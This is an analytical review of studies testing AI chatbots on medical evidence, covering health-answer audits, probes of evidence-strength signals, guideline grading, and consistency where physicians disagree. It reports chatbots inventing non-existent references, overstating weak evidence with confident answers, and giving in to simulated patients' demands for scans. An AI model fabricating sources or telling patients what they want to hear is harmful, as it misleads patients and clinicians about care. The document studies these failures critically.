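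BMJ Group's press release on the audit, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, misleadingly gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were highly problematic. The figure is almost certainly the share that were either somewhat or highly problematic, as it is in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, an opinion piece by the data scientist Carsten Eickhoff. If 58% were highly problematic, Grok would account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers from all five chatbots, a far larger excess than the barely significant one that Tiller and colleagues report.

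According to BMJ Group, the answers were consistently confident, with few caveats or disclaimers, and the chatbots refused only two questions. The press release doesn't include a count of the caveats, and the number of refusals is a poor substitute because chatbots should answer most of these questions with the evidence and its limits rather than refuse them.

More caveats would not always have earned a better rating either, because the raters looked for false balance, presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if they deserved similar weight. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, a co-author of the audit, lists hedging among the faults that open questions allow. A caveat about survival is informative when a cancer drug has been tested only in a single-arm trial, but a similar caveat about a well-tested vaccine could suggest a doubt that experts do not share.

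The audit's researchers wrote their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem. Their figure of about half is therefore not an error rate for ordinary health questions. Jeukendrup defends the approach by arguing that fear, headlines and prior beliefs shape the questions people really ask. That is a good reason to test leading questions, but it doesn't show how common they are. The chatbot versions tested are also out of date. Bruce Bassett, an AI researcher at Wits University, told Business Day that companies update their chatbots every few months.

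The chatbots did best on cancer and vaccines in the audit. Roughly a quarter of their answers in these fields were problematic, according to The Straits Times. This doesn't contradict the poor results on cancer drugs, because the two studies tested different things. A chatbot can correctly reject a bogus cancer cure and still omit the weaknesses in an approved drug's trial.

The audit's results on references are more relevant to omissions, because checking an answer's sources is one of the few ways to find what it left out. The researchers asked the chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. The median completeness score was 40%. None of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list, and some of the listed papers did not exist.

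### Tests of newer models

More recent studies have asked chatbots more ordinary questions and found better results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used patients' questions about respiratory conditions. Raters found 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74% for Grok 4.1. Major factual errors appeared in 3% to 7% of the answers. These results could be better than those of the BMJ Open audit because the models were better, the questions were easier or the standard for a bad answer was different.

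*Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* compared 100 answers from five models, including GPT-5.5, with guidelines. No answer contained harmful advice or directly contradicted a guideline, but Kimi and Gemini left out key information more often than the other models. ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and Gemini 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 3 for agreement with the guidelines.

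*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* is the closest of these studies to the cancer drug test. It put patients' questions about cancer pills to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The answers were highly accurate for both commonly prescribed and recently approved drugs, but only moderately complete. The researchers based the questions on standard fact sheets for patients. A chatbot could cover everything a patient needs to know about taking a pill without mentioning that the drug's main trial had no comparison group.

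## Asking 22 open models to grade the evidence for a claim

The cancer drug study counted what chatbots left out but could not show why. A model may never have learned how weak the evidence for a drug is. Or its internal calculations may contain some information about that weakness that its answers omit, in which case developers might be able to extract that information and show it to readers.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, a preprint based on experiments run in June 2026, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh of RWTH Aachen University asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for thousands of clinical claims. He then tried to predict each claim's reference grade from the models' internal calculations. These predictions were more accurate than the models' own answers, and he concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength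 that their answers do not reflect. His data support a weaker conclusion, because the signal comes mostly from the claims' wording and few of the reference grades came from people who had assessed the evidence.

### Where the grades came from

Tayebi Arasteh's software compiled 45,134 short claims from six public sources. Four of the sources supplied 20,611 claims with ratings of some kind, which he converted to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low.

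| Source | Graded claims | Basis of the grade | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Automated risk-of-bias score | "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces" (very low) |
| Catalogue of medical reversals | 395 | Presumed standing before the reversal | Lockable pesticide boxes did not reduce self-poisoning (high) |
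| Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US public health panel | 224 | Strength of the panel's finding | School-based asthma self-management is effective (high) |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Letter grade | "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy" (high) |

The 22 models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Twelve were general models such as Llama 3.3, six had extra medical training, and four had learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of other models.

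### Predicted grades and stated grades

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the end of each claim, fitted linear probes to those from 14,425 claims, and tested the probes on 3,093 others. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each grade. Because a probe is so simple, researchers often take its success as a sign that the information was already in the activations.

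He measured their success mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "very low", for example, this is the chance that the probe gives a higher "very low" score to a random claim with that grade than to a random claim without it. Random guessing would score 50 and perfect sorting 100. The 22 models' scores, each averaged over the four grades, had a median of 71.8 and ranged from 69.5 to 75.7. Probes fitted to shuffled grades had a median of 44.8.

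To get the stated grades, he gave each model a claim and told it to answer with exactly one of the four grades. A second version of the prompt added eight worked examples, two for each grade. The table gives medians across models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted or stated grades put the claims in the same order as the dataset's grades, and a correlation of 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

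| Measure | Probe | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade correct | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The preprint compares the accuracies with the 25% expected from blind guessing. But 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have beaten the typical probe. The probes had learned how common each grade was from thousands of examples. The models lacked this information, and their worked examples were misleading because they showed every grade equally often. This difference alone could explain much of the 25-point gap in accuracy.

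The rank correlations are better evidence, since a model can't improve its ordering of the claims just by knowing which grade is most common. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the dataset's grades, while the probes' predictions had a modest one.

The models also seem to have leaned towards one label whatever the claim. Without examples, they typically beat the probe on claims graded moderate, and with examples they beat it on claims graded high. They trailed it by 33 to 41 points on claims graded low or very low. If the dataset's grades are right, the models mostly overrated weak evidence, which would be related to certainty inflation.

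Tayebi Arasteh excluded six models from the test without examples because they gave a usable grade for fewer than half of the claims or gave the same grade more than 80% of the time. He argues that excluding them if anything understates the gap, but that depends on which grade they favoured. A model that always answered "low" would have matched the probe's accuracy, yet his rules would have excluded it.

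Larger models did no better on the probe test. In the Qwen3 family, which has six sizes built with the same recipe, the AUROC fell from 75.7 in the smallest model to 70.4 at 14 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 72.5 at 32 billion. Reasoning models scored about 2 points lower than the others, and medical training made no reliable difference. If the probes were detecting medical knowledge, one would generally expect larger models, reasoning models and medically trained models to score higher.

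### A signal made mostly of words

To find out what the probes were detecting, Tayebi Arasteh trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same claims. It counts words and short letter sequences, without regard to meaning, and uses no language model. Its AUROC was 78.9, about 7 points above the median probe and higher than the best one. Adding the activations did not improve the classifier for any of the 22 models. After he adjusted for the bag-of-words score, the correlation between the probe's score and the grade fell to 0.11 and was not significant in any model.

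Words can predict a quality grade even if they don't describe quality. For example, "glazed surfaces" probably marks a trial as dental. If dental trials tended to have worse risk-of-bias scores, a classifier could learn to give low grades to any text about teeth. The probes did pick up more than length, hedging words and how common the words were, since they scored about 11 points higher than a classifier that used only those features.

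The probes failed when the vocabulary changed, as a classifier that relies on vocabulary should. When he fitted them on two of the three grading systems and tested them on the third, the median AUROC was 52, about chance. On medical topics left out of the fitting, results ranged from 39 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. He attributes the high scores to topics whose claims all came from one source, so the probe only had to recognise the source.

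He also tested whether the probes were just detecting which claims are true, using a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated. The pattern that predicted the grade predicted truth only at chance (50.4), which fits his argument that evidence strength and truth are different things, as medical reversals show. But the test is weak because nearly all the low-grade claims in this set followed one template from a single collection of trial results, while the high-grade claims came from elsewhere. The grade was almost perfectly predictable there (99.9), which suggests that the pattern distinguished the sources rather than the strength of the evidence.

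In a further experiment, he added the grade pattern to the activations of six models while they generated text. This changed the certainty expressed in the text no more than adding a random pattern did. The signal may therefore play no part in how much certainty the text expresses, although he draws no causal conclusion from this.

The signal could still be used to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. A probe that separated claims graded low or very low from the rest had a median AUROC of 69.2 and was right 70.6% of the time. Since 73% of the test claims had those grades, flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often. The probe's ranking might help a clinician decide which claims to check first, though a plain text classifier does about as well, according to the preprint. Given the failure on unfamiliar grading systems, the flag would also need new training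 and testing before anyone relied on it for, say, colonoscopy recommendations.

### Problems with the grades

Trialstreamer supplied 96% of the graded claims, so the results mostly reflect its scores. Its software estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. Most trials scored well, so fixed cut-offs would have put nearly all of them in one grade. Tayebi Arasteh instead ranked the trials by score and graded the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. He acknowledges that these bands are relative and describes a check with fixed cut-offs, but the preprint does not report the results of that check.

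These grades come from ranking the trials, which puts a quarter of them in "very low" however sound they are. A GRADE panel would not arrive at them, because it starts evidence from randomised trials at "high".

All 395 reversals received the grade "high" on the assumption that each practice had once seemed well supported, which the catalogue cannot confirm. The grade also doesn't match the text of the claims. One that the preprint prints in full, about lockable boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, describes a trial in more than 50,000 households, reports that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning, and calls this a reversal. A model that read this claim could sensibly rate the evidence for the boxes as very low, but the scoring would mark that answer wrong.

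These reversals make up 77% of high-grade claims and are easy to recognise because they are about 130 words long, compared with 22 for a typical Trialstreamer claim. The "high" grade counts for a quarter of the averaged AUROC, though only 77 of the 3,093 test claims have that grade. If the probes recognised high-grade claims almost perfectly, the other three grades would have to average about 62 to produce the headline figure of 71.8. The preprint's test within a single source, where the probes can't use such shortcuts, gave a median of 59.9.

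Even the US Preventive Services Task Force's letter grades do not convert accurately to the common scale, because they reflect a service's benefit as well as the certainty of the evidence. On the common scale, a D is rated as very low evidence, although the Task Force may be reasonably sure that the service does no good overall. A C is rated as low, although the Task Force may be fairly certain of a small benefit.

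### Whether the models could have answered

The preprint claims in a heading that models "cannot state" the grade their activations encode, but acknowledges in its limitations section that other prompts or some extra training might narrow the gap. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes were trained on 14,425 graded claims while the models received eight examples or none.

A larger problem is that the models saw only the claim. The sentence about polished and glazed surfaces does not indicate how the researchers assigned treatments or whether they knew which was which. A dentist would not know either, and the prompt did not allow an answer such as "cannot tell". The study had no human comparison. If specialists shown the same sentences also did no better than chance, the problem would be the task.

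The Task Force's recommendations are different because its grades are public and a model could have learned them. These recommendations make up only 0.6% of the graded claims, and the preprint does not separately report how well the models stated their grades. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) asked language models to grade preventive services directly. The best-performing model matched the Task Force in 122 of 142 tests in a first round and 134 of 142 in a second. Some models can therefore state evidence-based grades for well-known recommendations, though perhaps only by reproducing grades from their training data.

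Johnson and Gaissmaier also found that the best model's advice agreed with the Task Force's 86% of the time when they gave the model worked examples and 96% when they asked it to reason step by step. Tayebi Arasteh told his models to answer with a single grade, which left no room for reasoning. He also tested no closed models, such as GPT-5 or Claude, and his largest models were older than GPT-5.

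His results are still a good reason to distrust the grade a small open model gives an isolated claim, but they don't establish that the model contains more accurate information about the evidence than its grades reflect.

### GPT-4o-mini's ratings of heart guidelines

Wang and Chen's cardiology results seem to show the opposite. They checked whether GPT-4o-mini endorsed each recommendation and also had it rate the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence from 1 to 5. On average, its ratings followed the American Heart Association's categories.

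| American Heart Association category | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Evidence level A (best trials) | 4.1–4.2 |
| Evidence level B | About 3.9 |
| Evidence level C (limited data or expert opinion) | 3.6–3.8 |
| Class 1 (strong) and class 3 (no benefit or harm) | Above 4.0 |
| Class 2a (moderate) | Just under 4.0 |
| Class 2b (weak) | About 3.6 |

The average ratings are in the right order but cover a narrow range. Recommendations based on expert opinion or limited data are rated only about half a point below those based on the best trial evidence, and a reader shown "3.7 out of 5" would be unlikely to suspect that a recommendation rested on expert opinion. Averages can also be in the right order when many individual ratings are wrong, so this result is compatible with poor accuracy on single claims, which the 22-model study measured.

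GPT-4o-mini also had a clue that Tayebi Arasteh had deliberately removed from his Task Force claims. In Wang and Chen's sample item, a heart scan "is reasonable" for certain patients with chest pain. The Heart Association uses those words for class 2a recommendations, so a model that had learned the convention could infer the strength of the recommendation from them. It could also make a fair guess at the level of evidence, because strong recommendations probably have better evidence on average. The wording might also explain why errors clustered in weakly supported recommendations, because the wording of a class 2b recommendation gives a model less reason to count it as supported.

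A separate part of Wang and Chen's study removed this help and gave results closer to the preprint's. They wrote questions from 8,533 systematic reviews published by Cochrane, a health research network, and asked the models to answer each one and rate the quality of the evidence without seeing the review. GPT-4o-mini chose the right quality rating from five options 32.1% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 38.8% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because GPT-4o extracted its ratings from the reviews' abstracts. In a manual check of 100 question-and-answer pairs, 86 were fully consistent with their source.

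GPT-5 also identified only 37% of the 1,054 questions for which a review had found too little evidence to give an answer. When it answered "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time. Answering "yes" or "no" to these questions goes further than the review did. Wang and Chen interpret the pattern as a tendency to give confident, plausible answers and to miss uncertainty or conflict.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A language model can often infer the strength of a recommendation from a guideline's phrasing, or recall a grade for advice that many texts repeat. It does much worse when it has to grade a finding from a sentence or question that gives no sign of the evidence behind it. Models also seem to do better when the evidence is well known. GPT-5's answers to the Cochrane questions were right 59.1% of the time for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for those with more than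 100 citations. Most of the single-trial findings in Trialstreamer are presumably relatively obscure.

Including the review's abstract in the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's answers from 60.3% to 91.6%. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 67.8% to an estimated 93.2%, which Wang and Chen extrapolated from 500 questions it had previously got wrong. These figures do not measure how much an abstract improves the quality ratings.

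### Agreement with human raters

Giving a model the studies would be a fairer test of whether it can grade evidence. The parastomal hernia experiment did this, but it covered only nine questions and also gave the model the panel's guideline. No study from 2026 appears to report how often a language model given only the studies matches human raters' overall GRADE rating.

Researchers have published more on risk of bias, usually by comparing models with people who apply Cochrane's checklists to randomised trials. The results vary widely. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, four models had kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 on the original checklist and only 0.06 to 0.13 on the revised one. The confidence intervals for the revised checklist all included zero, so the models' agreement with the human raters may have been no better than chance. *Large Language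 Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* also used the revised checklist and found that models matched the Cochrane reviewers' overall judgement for 57.5% of trials when assessing the effect of being assigned a treatment, and for 70% when assessing the effect of following it.

The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports agreement of 0.98 on the revised checklist for a system called otto-SR. That figure is Gwet's AC2, which can be much higher than kappa for the same ratings. The four models with kappas of 0.27 to 0.39, for instance, had AC2 values of 0.51 to 0.55. The choice of statistic may explain part of the difference between otto-SR's score and those kappas, though probably not all of it.

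People also disagree with each other about risk of bias, which limits how well any model can score. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on the overall judgement much more often than some pairs of humans were reported to agree, but clearly less often than the most consistent pairs, who agree roughly 80% of the time. On whether a trial had randomised its patients properly, ChatGPT-4o did about as well as a second human would.

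Risk of bias is only one part of a GRADE rating. Guyatt argued in a January 2026 piece for the EBHC Conference that AI tools may speed up the technical steps but cannot yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires. His group is building an AI instrument to rate certainty for reviews that compare two treatments.

*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool from the organisation behind GRADE. It applies explicit decision rules to each reason for lowering certainty and leaves a human in charge. The developers plan to add generative AI later. They are still evaluating the first version and have not published figures for its agreement with human raters. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of 20 studies, found 12 such tools, half of them still experimental and in need of human oversight.

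OpenEvidence, a commercial question-answering service for clinicians, already grades its answers by scoring the papers it retrieves, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its software at least has papers to assess, which the models in the 22-model study did not.

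## Model answers on cases where physicians disagree

Doctors can agree about the evidence and still advise the same patient differently, because they weigh benefits and harms differently. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 such cases to 12 language models and 25 physicians in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* Each model gave much the same recommendation every time it answered a given case, even when the physicians disagreed with one another.

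In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive intensive care, but perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are out of proportion. The doctor must either keep her on the ventilator, which requires a new central line, or take out the breathing tube and provide comfort care. State law and hospital policy allow either.

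GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from patients described in the medical literature. It also labelled how each option served or violated four ethical principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the choice depended mainly on clinical evidence. A second physician, who did not know the first one's verdict, had to approve every case that remained.

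The cases therefore test how models handle disagreement about values. Models might behave differently when experts disagree about the evidence, as the two panels did over probiotics for children.

The 25 physicians all practised in the United States, and the researchers recruited them mainly through academic medical centres. Each physician judged every case once, without seeing the labels. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the physicians' votes. In January 2026 the researchers gave each model every case ten times, at a setting that lets the output vary between runs. In the prompt, they instructed the model to act as an experienced physician and "clearly recommend one of the two choices".

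### Decision entropy

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the answers varied with binary entropy. If a share *p* of the answers favours one option, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. A 5 to 5 split gives the maximum of 1. A 9 to 1 split gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47, which is almost half the maximum.

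Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. A model that split its answers in that proportion would give ten identical answers less than 4% of the time, so chance cannot explain the difference.

The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 across models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. This is a weak test, though, because a model whose answers hardly ever vary has little variation in entropy to correlate with the physicians'.

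The physicians' entropy measures variation among 25 people, while a model's entropy measures variation among ten runs of one system. A physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent as a model, but the study did not test this.

Comparing different models with different physicians is fairer. The team used each respondent's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each of the four principles. The weights varied about as much among the 12 models as among the physicians, with no significant difference in variation. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, were further from the physicians' pooled weighting than 95% of the individual physicians were. These four gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, while the pooled physicians gave it 44%. The exact weights are uncertain because physicians who relabelled the cases agreed with one another on only 59% of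 the labels.

The consistency did not depend much on phrasing. Three models changed their answer less than 9% of the time when the researchers reworded a case, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated it unchanged. The rate rose to 23% when the researchers reversed ethically important details, such as which treatment the patient wanted, so the models still usually kept their original recommendation.

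The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July 2026, was even more consistent, giving at least nine matching answers out of ten on 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. The two models' usual recommendations differed on six cases, so a hospital that switched from one to the other could see some of the advice change without any new evidence or change in its patients.

### Two ways to represent disagreement

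Chandak and colleagues draw on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, to judge whether such consistency is a fault. That paper describes several ways for a model to reflect a range of views, including distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary in proportion to opinion in some reference group, and Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the full range of reasonable views.

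If physicians split 18 to 7 on a case, a model with distributional pluralism would recommend the majority's option to about 72 patients in 100 and the other option to about 28. Each patient would get one recommendation and no sign that physicians disagreed. To discover the disagreement, patients would have to ask repeatedly or compare answers with one another.

Overton pluralism suits a patient who asks once much better. In the case of the premature baby, such an answer might read as follows (this example is invented):

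"Doctors could reasonably recommend either course. Some would continue intensive care because you want it and your daughter's future is still uncertain. Others would recommend comfort care because they think the likely benefit of the treatment doesn't justify the distress it is causing her."

The answer could still end with a recommendation, which many families would want. But they would also learn from it that the choice depends on values they may not share with the doctor.

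Describing a range of views can create false balance if the views have very unequal support, and it can turn into general hedging. Johnson and Gaissmaier found that when models' preventive-care advice departed from the US Preventive Services Task Force's, it was mainly because the models avoided definitive statements. An answer about a disputed question should therefore explain what the experts disagree about and roughly how many take each side, though a model may not have reliable information about either.

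A forced choice cannot test whether a model would describe the range of views unprompted, because the prompt tells it to pick one option. The models' written explanations offer some indirect evidence. They mentioned an average of 86% of the principles that favoured each option, so the models seldom ignored the other side completely. But an explanation could earn full marks by discussing both autonomy and harm without telling the patient that reasonable doctors would choose differently.

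Chandak and colleagues also retested ten of the models without the instruction to choose, and about 99% of the answers still recommended one option. But the prompt listed two numbered choices, which encourages the models to pick one. A better test would let a patient ask an open question, then score whether the answer included the disagreement among doctors and the reasons for it.

### The study of unnecessary tests

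A study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, led by Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health organisation Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, tested whether six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could recognise when a patient does not need a test or treatment. Two professional bodies disagree on the answer to one of the study's questions.

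The team started from 15 recommendations of Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value care that began in the United States in 2012. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* reports that, for each recommendation, the researchers wrote ten scenarios in which doctors should hold back and five in which they should act. For instance, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture does not need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may need one. Each model answered all 225 scenarios three times, for a total of 4,050 answers across all models.

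The table combines the published error rates with the number of answers that this design implies.

| Scenarios | Answers | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Test or treatment needed | 1,350 | 0.6% |
| Test or treatment not needed | 2,700 | 5.4% |
| – Ultrasound for a small thyroid nodule | 180 | 42.8% |
| – Routine electrocardiogram (ECG) at low risk | 180 | 28.3% |
| – The other 13 recommendations | 2,340 | About 0.8% |

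Thyroid nodules and ECGs thus account for about 128 of the roughly 146 answers that recommended something unnecessary. Ariel told Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, that the models stumble "primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate". This fairly describes the thyroid results, since the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about which nodules smaller than 1 cm need an ultrasound. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have accurately followed one body's guidance.

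According to ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, most of the models' ECG recommendations came in scenarios where the patient described palpitations, which may justify the test. The campaign's advice covers only "asymptomatic, low-risk patients", according to *Choosing Wisely*, a summary for family doctors. The ECG results are therefore weak evidence of how models handle expert disagreement. This means the finding that models do worse where experts disagree depends mostly on a single topic, where "worse" means departing from the side that the researchers had scored as correct.

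The differences between models are more informative. Laban said that on disputed questions one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80%. Yet each model rarely changed its recommendation when the team repeated a scenario. The study of physicians' priorities also found that individual models were consistent but disagreed with one another. A person with a small nodule might get opposite advice from two chatbots, and the same advice from each if they asked again. The error rates measure only whether an answer recommended the test, not whether it mentioned the dispute.

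The low overall error rate might not hold in ordinary conversations. The researchers phrased the questions neutrally, from a doctor's point of view, and wrote the scenarios so that the right decision would be clear. Báo Mới's *AI y tế 'thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót'* reports that an AI system graded the answers before physicians reviewed them. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency patients who pressed for particular treatments, and models gave in to 44% of requests for CT scans. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that clinical AI tools suggested more treatments than physicians did.

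### What varied practice can reveal

When doctors treat similar patients differently, researchers can compare the results. Suppose 1,000 patients have a condition treatable with surgery or drugs, and about one in five has a bad outcome with either treatment. If half get each treatment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the rate of bad outcomes extends about 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If 950 have surgery and 50 take drugs, it extends about 11 points, and the 50 are probably unusual patients. If all 1,000 have surgery, researchers can't use their results to compare the two treatments.

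Such comparisons are observational, so they are weaker evidence than randomised trials. But disagreement also makes trials easier to run, since a doctor who is sure that surgery is better will be reluctant to assign it at random.

If many doctors consulted the same few models and followed their advice, practice could become more uniform and some of these comparisons would disappear. Chandak and colleagues warn of a related danger, in which one model becomes the default source of advice and its answers reflect the same priorities even for patients who do not share them. They are mainly concerned that patients would lose access to other views. The loss of evidence is a further conjecture. Their study and the one on unnecessary tests measured how models answer written cases, but not whether doctors follow the advice, whether practice becomes more uniform as a result, or whether researchers lose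 useful comparisons.

The outcome would also depend on how many models doctors use. If one hospital's model recommended ultrasound for small thyroid nodules and another's did not, whether a patient got the test would depend partly on which software the hospital had bought. Comparing patients across these hospitals could be more reliable than comparing patients whose doctors made their own choices, provided the hospitals were otherwise similar and kept good records. This comparison would not be possible if a single model dominated.

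Medical advice often varies. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, used a language model to compare answers drawn from 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres. When both handbooks in a pair addressed a question, the model classified their advice as substantively different in 19.8% of comparisons and directly contradictory in 0.06%. Some of these differences may suit the centres' different patients. But the handbooks contain no data on patient outcomes, so the differences alone cannot show which advice works better.

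Much of the variation among doctors also harms patients without helping researchers learn anything. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold is not testing an open question. An unnecessary back scan can reveal a harmless disc bulge, which may lead to worry and further treatment. HealthDay's *greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 US internists and their Medicare patients. Patients were less likely to receive any of 25 low-value services if their doctor scored in the top quarter on a test of clinical knowledge. The study cannot prove that knowledge made the difference, but it suggests some variation comes from gaps in what doctors know. Chandak and colleagues also cite Cutler and colleagues (2019), who found that physicians' beliefs predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did.

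This is a strong argument for consistency on settled questions, and the models' low error rate on 13 of the 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations looks like a benefit. The argument is much weaker for open questions, where everyone may settle on the wrong treatment. Guidelines already carry this risk, as when they recommended compression stockings after a stroke, but a weak recommendation leaves doctors room to differ. A model that restates a weak recommendation as a firm one, as GPT-5 often did with the colonoscopy guidelines, could reduce that room.

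Even for open questions, haphazard variation in how doctors treat patients is a slow and unreliable way to learn. A randomised trial would usually give a better answer, and a model could help by telling doctors that the question is unsettled and that a trial is recruiting.

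## The dispute over paclitaxel-coated devices for leg arteries

Vascular specialists in Europe disagree about whether doctors should keep using balloons and stents coated with the drug paclitaxel in people whose legs hurt when they walk. This dispute is mostly about evidence, unlike the cases that divided physicians over values. A guideline panel restricted the devices in 2026, a group of specialists objected in print within months, and relevant studies are still running. A good answer to a clinician's question about the devices has to cover all of this.

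In peripheral arterial disease, fatty deposits narrow the arteries that supply the legs. Many patients have intermittent claudication, a pain that comes on with walking and fades with rest. If exercise and drugs don't help enough, a doctor can widen the artery from inside with a balloon and may leave a stent to hold it open. Tissue often grows back and narrows the artery again (restenosis). Paclitaxel, a drug coated onto some balloons and stents, slows this growth. *The ups and downs of paclitaxel-coated balloons and paclitaxel eluting stents* (Müller-Hülsbeck, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 15.2% of patients needed a repeat procedure at the same spot within three years of treatment with a coated balloon, compared with 31.1% after an uncoated one.

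### From the first warning to the 2026 update

The safety concern dates from December 2018, when Konstantinos Katsanos and colleagues pooled summary results from 28 randomised trials, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Paclitaxel-coated devices*. At five years, 14.7% of patients treated with paclitaxel had died, compared with 8.1% of those treated without it. The FDA warned doctors in 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *No higher risk of death with paclitaxel-coated devices, FDA says* gives the agency's figures from three trials with 1,090 patients, in which 19.8% of those treated with paclitaxel and 12.7% of those treated without it had died at five years. The FDA's trials probably overlap with the 28 in the pooled analysis, so they are not independent confirmation.

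More data then weakened the concern. Researchers followed patients in the old trials for longer, determined the survival status of more of them, and ran new studies. In July 2023 the FDA wrote to doctors that the data did "not support an excess mortality risk" (FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices to Treat Peripheral Arterial Disease* (2023)). The European Society for Vascular Surgery (ESVS) adopted that statement, according to a Dutch national guideline, Richtlijnendatabase's *Perifeer Arterieel Vaatlijden (PAV)*.

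The FDA relied on an updated meta-analysis of randomised trials and on five other studies. Those five studies followed patients for an average of only 1.7 to 3.5 years, according to the FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons and Stents for Peripheral Arterial Disease*, so they could not rule out an excess of deaths that appears at five years.

Nordanstig, Behrendt and colleagues (2024) then advised, in *European Society for Vascular Surgery (ESVS) 2024 Clinical Practice Guidelines*, that coated balloons "should be considered" for less extensive narrowings in the thigh and behind the knee, after an ordinary balloon has opened the artery. They graded this recommendation class IIa (moderate strength) and level A (the best evidence), and wrote that the mortality concerns had "largely been refuted".

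Two Swedish trials reopened the question in September 2025. *Paclitaxel-coated versus uncoated devices for infrainguinal endovascular revascularisation* (Nordanstig, James and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, SWEDEPAD 2, which randomly assigned 1,155 patients with claudication to coated or uncoated devices. Quality of life at one year was nearly the same in both groups (mean difference −0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.66 to 0.62). More patients died in the coated group over five years, but the difference was not significant over the whole follow-up.

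SWEDEPAD 1 tested the devices in patients at risk of losing a leg to poor circulation. The devices did not reduce major amputations (hazard ratio 1.05, 0.87 to 1.27). A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference.

In June 2026, Endovascular Today's *ESVS Focused Update of PAD Guidelines Addresses Safety Concerns of Paclitaxel* reported that the ESVS had revised its advice, mainly because of SWEDEPAD 2. According to Interventional News' *SWEDEPAD 2 prompts guideline update for asymptomatic PAD and intermittent claudication*, coated devices now "may be considered only for selected cases with restenosis", after a frank discussion of their uncertain safety. In the 2024 guideline, "should be considered" means class IIa and "may be considered" means class IIb, so the new wording implies a weaker recommendation as well as a narrower one.

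In September, Fanelli, Holden and colleagues (2026) published their objection in *When should clinical practice guidelines change?*, arguing that SWEDEPAD 2 "does not, by itself, overturn over a decade of accumulated evidence".

### What the death figures show

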